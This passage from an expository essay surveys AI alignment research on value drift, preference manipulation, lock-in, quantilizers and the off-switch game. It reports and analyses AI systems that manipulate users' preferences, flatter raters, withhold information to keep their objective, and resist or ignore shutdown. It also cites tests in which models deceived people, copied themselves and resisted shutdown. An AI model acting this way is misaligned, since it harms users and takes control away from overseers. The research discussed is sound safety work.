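The errors described so far arise in a single round of learning. But developers keep collecting feedback and releasing new versions while users change their minds, partly because of the AI systems they use. Small errors might add up over many rounds, or later rounds might correct them.

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what this depends on. Let the error be the gap between the proxy and what people want, measured on a single scale. In each round, people and developers correct a fraction c of the existing error, and a new random error with a typical size of 1 appears:

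next error = (1 − c) × current error + new random error.

Without correction, the new errors partly cancel out, so the typical error after n rounds is √n, or 10 after 100 rounds. With a correction of c = 0.1, it settles near 2.3. A constant bias b pushes the proxy in the same direction every round, so it adds up to nb without correction and settles at b/c with it. The table uses a bias of 0.5 per round. If c is negative, each round amplifies the existing error.

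| Fraction corrected (c) | Typical random error after 100 rounds | Random error in the long run | Error from bias after 100 rounds | Error from bias in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 411 | No limit | 1,305 | No limit |
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 50 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5 | 5 |

Any steady correction limits how large the error can grow. But when correction is weak, even a small bias does far more damage in the long run than random errors.

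### What determines the rate of correction

c is above zero only if the feedback reveals the error and the training responds to it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, show that common training data can fail to reveal the error. They tracked four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through fine-tuning on example answers and then through further training on human preferences. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

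Fine-tuning set the models' values, often very early in training. In one model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Standard preference training usually changed the models' values less, although one method raised the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which those answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' values.

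More feedback therefore doesn't guarantee more correction. If both answers in a comparison contain the same error, the labeler's choice can't reduce it.

### Moral change or noise

Correction also depends on people giving feedback that reflects what they want, and their judgements aren't stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description gave eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. A session contained 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over periods of up to two weeks.

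On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs. Some also changed how they weighed the features. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that a person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were relatively stable on both counts. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

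Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features. If they were simply tired, a developer should probably ignore the change, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, and suggest also asking people for their reasons. The study covered only a few days and hypothetical decisions, so it doesn't show how much people's values change over years.

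The difference between change and noise affects how much correction is desirable. Suppose people's values really drift by a typical amount of 1 per round, and each round of feedback measures them with a random error of typical size s. The developer moves the proxy a fraction c of the way towards the latest measurement. In the long run, the typical gap between the proxy and people's values is

√((1 + c²s²) / (1 − (1 − c)²)).

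If s is 5, the gap is about 2.4 with c = 0.2 but 5.1 with c = 1, because at c = 1 the developer follows every measurement exactly and copies all the noise. If s is only 1, the best value of c is about 0.6. A developer will therefore correct too much after mistaking noise for moral change, and too little after the opposite mistake.

### Preferences that the system can change

Regular retraining may keep the proxy close to people's current preferences, but an AI system can also close the gap by changing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose scoring of events depends on a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, so the same action can get a different score later.

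In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the system loses 100 points for showing the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment has a positive total from the third step on. Its score is accurate, because by then Bob does like what he sees.

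Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the system can get a higher average score after the change than it ever could without it, changing the person always produces a higher total score over a long enough period. For instance, if the change lowers the score by 50 points at first and then adds one extra point a day, the system is ahead after 50 days.

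Planning over a shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a good reaction at first but makes users trust the system less later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step has an incentive to recommend it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this problem.

Developers could choose a different rule for whose preferences count. For example, Alice might ask her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later ask it to order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but ordering the food would make her earlier request pointless. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a serious drawback in each.

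| Preferences that count | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system may gain by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system has even more reason to change people |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still change people |
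| Current ones, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those that apply to the next step only | The system is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push people away from it |
| All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

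Sticking to someone's original preferences can leave them worse off, even though it seems safe. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system designed to serve his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, which would lose him 10 points per step by his new preferences.

Standard RLHF resembles the rule that counts final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get a higher rating by persuading the rater, which is one way to understand sycophancy.

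Retraining doesn't necessarily undo the change in Bob, because he would now ask for more conspiracy theories. The measured error would be close to zero, even though the system's behaviour would be far from what he originally wanted.

We can't tell from the mathematics whether this gap is a loss. The same numbers could describe a system that persuades someone to take up exercise, which they hate at first and later love. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the formal structure can make the same influence seem desirable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

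### Assistants that hold people to their old values

An assistant can also slow down changes that people would have made without it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that best fit current social conditions, and by default it moves by 0.002 per step. People move towards this point as they learn from experience. They also move towards their neighbours' values and towards their assistant's picture of their own values, which is always slightly out of date.

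For one person with no neighbours and steady drift, the long-run distance between the person's values and the best-fitting ones is

(drift / w) × (1 + α/λ),

where w is the rate at which the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the person. If the assistant has no influence, this is just drift divided by w, which matches b/c in the simple model. If α equals λ, the distance doubles, as though people corrected their errors half as fast.

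The table uses the paper's default values for drift (0.002) and w (0.05). The last column applies the same equations to a single abrupt change in conditions.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's updating rate (λ) | Long-run distance | Steps to close half the gap after an abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 27 |

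A persuasive assistant therefore does much less harm if it quickly detects that the person has changed. In the full simulations, recovery times similarly rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with α = 0.5, the population was still badly adapted when the run ended, 120 steps after an extreme shock. Tomašev and colleagues describe this population as trapped, but under the single-person equations, anyone in stable conditions eventually recovers.

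People in that run kept using their assistants throughout. In the model, people stop when the assistant's picture of their values differs too much from the values they hold, so they have no reason to stop when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

The delay can also spread to institutions that follow public opinion. If the institutions adjust to people's values as quickly as people learn from experience, social conditions change at half the speed of the outside pressures on them, even when assistants have no influence. The fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

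These results assume that it is good for people to adapt to new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish beneficial adaptation from harmful change. If a society were abandoning human rights, assistants that held people to their older values might protect them. The simulations also give everyone a similar assistant, and the rates are assumed rather than measured from real users.

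### Opinions that come back as evidence

An assistant that serves many people can also pass opinions between them. *Lock-in* means that nobody can change the values that steer the future any longer, though some researchers also use the word for entrenched beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models could cause lock-in by learning users' beliefs, repeating them to users, and then learning them again from users who have become more confident.

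In the formal model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI system pools everyone's estimates and reports the result. People then treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own estimates.

Suppose there are 100 users, and the system and the users each give the other's reports 20% of their stated weight. If every user contributes one unit of evidence, the system's report contains 100 × 0.2 = 20 units. Each user then takes 20 × 0.2 = 4 units back from it, and another round trip turns these 4 units into 16. New measurements still arrive at the old rate, so they soon make almost no difference compared with the recycled evidence. If both sides use a weight of only 5%, each user gets back a quarter of a unit, and the recycled evidence shrinks with each round trip.

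With N − 1 users and trust levels λ₁ and λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a wrong value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1; otherwise, its estimate converges to the truth. Above this threshold, the loop amplifies confidence in early mistakes faster than new evidence can correct them, much as a negative c amplifies errors in the simple model.

However, a wrong value may still be close to the truth. In the example with 20% trust, if the measurement errors are independent, the final estimate is typically off by only about 6% of a single measurement's error. The danger is greater if everyone's early information is wrong in the same direction, because accurate information that arrives later can hardly move the consensus. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a large number of users doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

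To see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language, they gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions on questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, another copy summarized all the opinions, and the 100 copies consulted the summary and updated their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

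The result held across eight runs, but it is unclear whether it applies to people. The researchers told the copies how much to trust the summary, and the copies received no new evidence that could have changed their beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of a feedback loop among real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged these in a tree. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. If users and models reinforce each other's beliefs, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new model version trained on data from more recent users is released.

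By the main measure, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which the researchers had data. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

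Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell. A new model version might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. What people type is also an imperfect guide to their opinions, since someone can ask about fewer political topics and still hold the same views. The data are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't show that anyone became locked into a false belief.

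### Slow failures of whole societies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, described a slow failure of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is much better at achieving goals that people can measure than goals they can't. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As companies and governments rely more on such systems, profits rise and complaints fall, but both become worse measures of how well people's lives are going.

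At first, people notice the worst results, improve the measures and add new rules. Christiano expects this to get harder as society becomes too complex for people to understand. They will then need AI systems to find and repair the problems, and they will judge the repairs by what they can measure. People can lose their influence over where society is heading in this way without anyone making a dramatic mistake or any AI system rebelling.

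In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about *gradual disempowerment*. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if each system does what its operator asks. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do. People who had lost their economic importance would also find it harder to defend their political rights.

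Tomašev and colleagues think the trust trap could contribute to gradual disempowerment. People can control a system only if they can tell when to override it, and heavy reliance on assistants may weaken that ability.

These stories describe how a society might fail, not how likely failure is or how long it would take. In the simple model, a persistent bias alone doesn't cause failure, because steady correction limits the error. With a bias of 0.5 per round and c = 0.1, the error stays at 5. If c instead halves every 20 rounds because the problems become harder to understand, the error rises from 5 to about 30 after 100 rounds and keeps growing. Christiano's prediction therefore depends heavily on the claim that people's ability to correct mistakes will decline, which is much harder to test than the claim that they measure the wrong things.

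### Whether people would notice in time

People will probably notice some bad results. Users noticed at once when GPT-4o began to flatter them, but that change was sudden and obvious. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that slower changes are harder to detect. In a long conversation, a system may rely more and more on its own earlier guesses about the user and less on the user's latest message, while the user finds the system increasingly familiar and helpful.

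In Yao's example, an exhausted employee repeatedly refuses to write a report due in the morning. The assistant keeps urging them to finish it, and they eventually give in, feel proud of themselves and trust the assistant more. Yao offers no data on how common this is. The employee might have lost their job without the report, so we can't easily say whether the assistant manipulated them or gave them good advice.

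Competition could speed up correction, because unhappy users can switch to another assistant. It might also break the feedback loop in Qiu and colleagues' model. If the 100 users split evenly between ten assistants that didn't learn from one another, each unit of evidence would come back as 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 units instead of 4, so the feedback would shrink each round. But real assistants learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same opinions. Competitors who wanted Bob's attention would have the same reason to show him conspiracy theories. Competition works best on errors that customers can see and dislike, but Christiano mainly worries about errors that look like success.

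Legitimate moral change can also look like drift. An assistant that held its users to the majority views of a slave-owning society would have treated growing opposition to slavery as an error. The more effectively it corrected this "error", the longer slavery might have lasted. A high value of c is therefore desirable only if the values that serve as the standard are good or can improve. Researchers can measure how fast people's values change, and experiments could show how much AI systems contribute. But these measurements alone can't establish whether the change is a mistake, and people whose values have already changed will tend to judge the change by their new values.

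## Limiting optimization and correcting the objective

Developers can limit how far a system optimizes its objective, revise the objective as problems appear, or judge the system's actions instead of their results. Any of these can keep an error in the objective from doing its full damage, if certain assumptions hold.

### Goldilocks' law

The information bound that Marklund and colleagues prove concerns an agent that optimizes without restraint. They also prove that a restrained agent can be useful even if its proxy contains very little information. The agent starts from the courses of action that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. If several are tied, it begins by picking among them at random. It then chooses new probabilities P to maximize

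λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is the random starting choice. Here λ multiplies the reward and not the penalty, so a higher λ means stronger optimization. The solution is the Boltzmann rule again, with λ in place of k.

In Theorem 3, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, Marklund and colleagues show that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than the starting choice, provided that the tied courses of action sometimes differ in true reward. If they were always equally good, choosing among them would gain nothing.

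The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise. Reducing η can make the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. As λ rises from zero, expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the starting courses of action. This rate is positive, so a little optimization must help, but the gain may be tiny. If half the courses of action are worth 0.8 and half 1.0, the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.01, true reward initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ.

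The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy with its sign reversed would do harm at any λ above zero. Even with a good proxy, someone has to find the right λ. Suppose an agent running an energy grid can choose among a huge number of plans, half worth 0.8 and half worth 1.0, and the proxy scores these correctly. A few other plans cause a blackout and are worth 0, but the proxy scores them 2. The table shows expected true reward under the Boltzmann rule.

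| λ | One plan in a thousand causes a blackout | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

A λ of 8 is close to ideal if one plan in a million is bad, but terrible if one in a thousand is. To choose λ well, the developer would need to know how common the bad plans are and how much the proxy overrates them, and could probably use that knowledge to fix the proxy.

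Marklund and colleagues interpret KL penalties and early stopping, the usual restraints on language models, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. These limits can be too loose even when they look strict. For instance, the legal-reasoning model lost much of its accuracy before it had diverged far from the original model.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimization that comes with a guarantee about harm. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

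Taylor's *quantilizer* starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. At q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it tends toward picking the highest-scoring action a trader might ever take.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

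expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If ordinary trading causes a crash on one day in a million, the quantilizer causes one on at most one day in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the proxy.

In the grid example with one bad plan in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose a bad plan once in 10,000 tries and achieve an expected true reward of 0.9999. It uses only the ranking of the plans, so it would do equally well if the proxy scored the bad ones at two million instead of two. A KL penalty gives weaker protection against rare actions. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, a divergence of 0.15 nats was enough to raise an output's probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100. A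 quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most 1 in 10 million.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of ordinary harm. If engineers have run a grid for 1,000 days without a blackout, the daily risk of one could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Multiplying that by 100 gives 30%, which is too high to be reassuring.

The risk from quantilizing also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in ordinary behaviour, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in a billion. A system that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.01, could raise the probability of each step to 1 in 10 and the probability of the disaster to 1 in 1,000. A system that quantilizes once over complete plans could raise the probability of the disaster to at most 1 in 10 million, but the developers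 would need a distribution over complete plans.

Finally, the bound assumes that an action does no more harm when a machine takes it than when a person does. A thousand copies of a trading system that all sell at the same moment could violate that assumption.

### What restraint costs

If the proxy scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer gets most of the available improvement without extreme optimization:

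| Fraction q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Maximum multiple of ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | 1,000,000 |

Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 raises the average score by about a quarter but allows ten times as much harm. Moderate restraint therefore seems worth the lower score, at least for routine work.

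Quantilization is much less useful if the benefits depend on actions that people almost never take. Suppose ordinary researchers would find a particular cure once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in 10 billion attempts, because the inequality that limits harm also limits benefits. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restricting capabilities reduces the value an AI system can produce, and they consider reducing the risk without this loss an open problem.

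Competition makes restraint harder to maintain. A company that lowers a quantilizer's q to optimize harder gets the whole benefit of better results, while other people suffer much of the harm from a market crash or a blackout. A rule that applied to every company would help, but regulators would need a way to measure how hard a system optimizes. They could check q for a quantilizer, but most deployed systems have no single number like it.

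### Holding other things steady

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to repair an objective that omits some things people care about. They assume that true utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, which rules out increasing returns. They also keep the compactness condition under which incomplete objectives do unlimited harm.

One remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so that any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true utility. But the system may then be unable to increase the proxy. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, which already uses up all the resources. If the system must keep diversity and well-being at 7, it can't raise the sum of revenue and engagement, and true utility stays at 16 out of a possible 20.

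The designers would do better to put revenue and diversity in the proxy and hold engagement and well-being steady. The system would then move revenue and diversity to 5 each, raising true utility to 18. If the designers next put engagement and well-being in the proxy and held the other two steady, true utility would reach its maximum of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, repeatedly updating the proxy converges to the best possible state under two conditions. Each updated proxy must include the attributes for which another unit of resources adds the most and the least true utility, and the system must hold everything else steady.

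Designers tend to leave attributes they can't measure out of the objective, and a system can't easily hold these attributes steady because nobody can measure them. Some researchers have instead tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Updating the proxy at intervals

In the other remedy, which doesn't require holding anything steady, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either sends the system a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the system off. Without further assumptions, the best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the system off immediately. If left on, the system could destroy a huge amount of diversity between two checks for a negligible gain in revenue.

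Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as necessary to increase the ones in the proxy. Their Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. If the system moves slowly enough that the world stays this close between checks, true utility increases every period until the highest sensitivities outside the proxy equal those inside it.

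In the recommender example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities at the start. Suppose the system raises each of them by 1 a week and takes the resources evenly from diversity and well-being. True utility rises from 16 to 20 over four weeks, when all four attributes are at 5. The designers should then stop the system. If they wait another two weeks, true utility will fall back to 16.

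To stop optimization in time, the designers have to know which attributes currently matter most, so they need some idea of the current level of well-being. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update was a correction of this kind, but a gradual decline in a community's well-being would be much harder to notice.

Updating can also greatly reduce how much information the designer must supply. In the toy case with a million groups of outcomes, the agent could first find out which group it can reach and then ask about it, so the designer would need to provide only a few bits about that group. Marklund and colleagues list three sources of such information. The designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn from the environment what the designer wants. They leave it to future work to establish when such updating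 prevents a catastrophe.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare updating a system's objective with writing a contract that people expect to renegotiate once they know more. They also warn that a capable system that predicts a change to its objective may withhold information from the designer to keep its current one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee assumes that the system doesn't interfere with updates, so we need to know when a system would have a reason to interfere.

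### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims only to give a person what she wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can allow the action or press the off switch.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would press the switch |
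|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. So the robot prefers to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

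This works only because her decision carries information about U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, where p is at least one half. The expected value of acting is then 20p − 10, and that of waiting is 10p − 10e. Waiting is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

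| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, a robot that is 95% confident its action is what she wants acts without asking her. A robot that is certain about her preferences defers only if she never makes a mistake. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

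They assume that the robot's belief about U is normally distributed, and they model mistakes with a formula like the one for noisy labelers, in which people err less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, finding that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the interaction differently but reaches a similar conclusion, that the robot defers less if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows her to be irrational.

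### When the robot has the wrong model

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is accurate. But a robot can be overconfident because its model of what people want leaves something out. For example, a recommender system might be 99% confident that a change to the feed is good because its model omits well-being. If it also assumes that managers make the wrong decision 10% of the time, it has a reason to make the change without asking them.

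Even an attempt to switch the system off wouldn't convince it. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after seeing a manager reach for the switch would be

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 92%.

The system would still expect a gain of about 8.3 from going ahead. If it treated repeated attempts as independent evidence, its confidence would fall to 55% after two attempts and 12% after three. But if its model assigned zero probability to the change being bad, it would treat every attempt as a mistake, and no number of attempts would lower its confidence.

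Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2018 and gave examples in which errors in the reward function that a robot reasons about remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. An error in the robot's model of human mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose a robot is 80% confident in an action and believes that people err 30% of the time, when they really err 5% of the time. It calculates a value of 5 for waiting and 6 for acting, so it acts, even though the true value of waiting was 7.5.

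The opposite mistake, overestimating people's judgement, is less dangerous. The robot will defer too often, which loses some value but leaves people able to stop it. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that a robot can do better for an imperfect person by inferring what she wants than by following every order, but that it performs worse if it is wrong about what matters to her or how rational she is. They suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

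Even if the model is correct, the robot has less reason to defer as it learns what people want and becomes less uncertain. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that such a robot might also try to resolve its uncertainty in ways people would object to, such as scanning someone's brain.

### When the robot knows things people don't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has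 these payoffs:

| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy for the two of them is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait for permission only with modern code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoffs.

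The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting them exchange a limited amount can each make the assistant defer less often.

In this example, the person benefits when the assistant bypasses her. But she can't easily tell whether an assistant is ignoring her because it knows something she doesn't or because its objective is wrong. So she might reasonably prefer an assistant that always waits, even if that leaves her worse off by 0.75 per task.

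### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A power-grid agent trained to imitate engineers gets no reward for reducing outages, so it has no incentive to loosen the grid's safety thresholds unless engineers do so themselves.

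Carlsmith uses this distinction to answer Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it optimized for them hard enough, but sees no need to build such a system. Developers can aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist shutdown, with no long-term aims of its own. Even perfect long-term goals wouldn't make a system respect human control, since taking power would help it achieve them.

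A system that refuses to lie, in Carlsmith's sense, checks whether the action it is considering is a lie. It doesn't try to minimize the total number of lies, so it won't tell one now to avoid telling five later. Similarly, a system that follows instructions in this way accepts an instruction to shut down, while one that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

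Carlsmith argues that this approach tolerates larger errors in a system's values. Suppose training produces a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the system still refuses to lie when lying would help it gain power, the difference needn't be catastrophic. A powerful maximizer of schmonesty would be much more dangerous, because it might seek out the cases where schmonesty and honesty differ.

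Marklund and colleagues give the main reason developers won't simply abandon outcome-based objectives. With such an objective, they could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves. A system that only imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know how to do. Asking experts to score each proposed action would allow more originality, but their scores would be another proxy, with the usual risk that raters mistake polish for quality.

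Carlsmith agrees that people will want systems that pursue results over years, but doesn't think they will need systems that care about the whole future of the universe. A system could pursue a goal only because someone instructed it to, and different copies could receive different instructions. Many useful tasks, such as monitoring other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, don't require long-term goals.

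Once a system pursues a long-term result, its rules about actions obstruct it, and it has an incentive to find a route they don't cover. Carlsmith calls this the *nearest unblocked neighbor* problem. A system that won't lie might find a way to take power without lying, and a sufficiently capable system would have many such ways to choose from.

The rules also need the right weight. Suppose a system values success at 100 and a lie at −50. It will lie if doing so raises its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. If it values success at 1,000, an increase of just over 5 points is enough. If the rule against lying has infinite weight, the system might care about nothing except minimizing the chance that something it does counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore favours finite weights that developers balance carefully.

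The evidence from actual systems is mixed. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, reviewed it in response to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In tests, AI systems had deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown. They mostly did so for recognizable purposes, such as being helpful or finishing a task, and Carlsmith had not seen especially worrying cases of a system doing so for strange long-term goals. He also found it encouraging that AI systems usually follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training. Still, when a system resists shutdown to finish an ordinary task, it shows that rules can have too little weight even in a system without grand ambitions.

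Systems that could do enormous damage would have to be far more reliable than that. A system that faced 100 opportunities for serious misconduct a day and refused 99.99% of them would have a 97% chance of failing at least once within a year. Whether one failure is catastrophic depends on what the system can accomplish before anyone stops it. Carlsmith therefore also wants developers to limit a system's opportunities to seize power, instead of relying on its motivations alone.

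## How wrong values translate into the worth of the long-run future

Suppose restraint and correction both fail, and AI systems with slightly wrong values end up steering much of the future. How much people lose depends on the size of the error and on how the parts of a future combine into its total worth. With the same error, people could lose 1% of the best possible value or nearly all of it, depending on how those parts combine.

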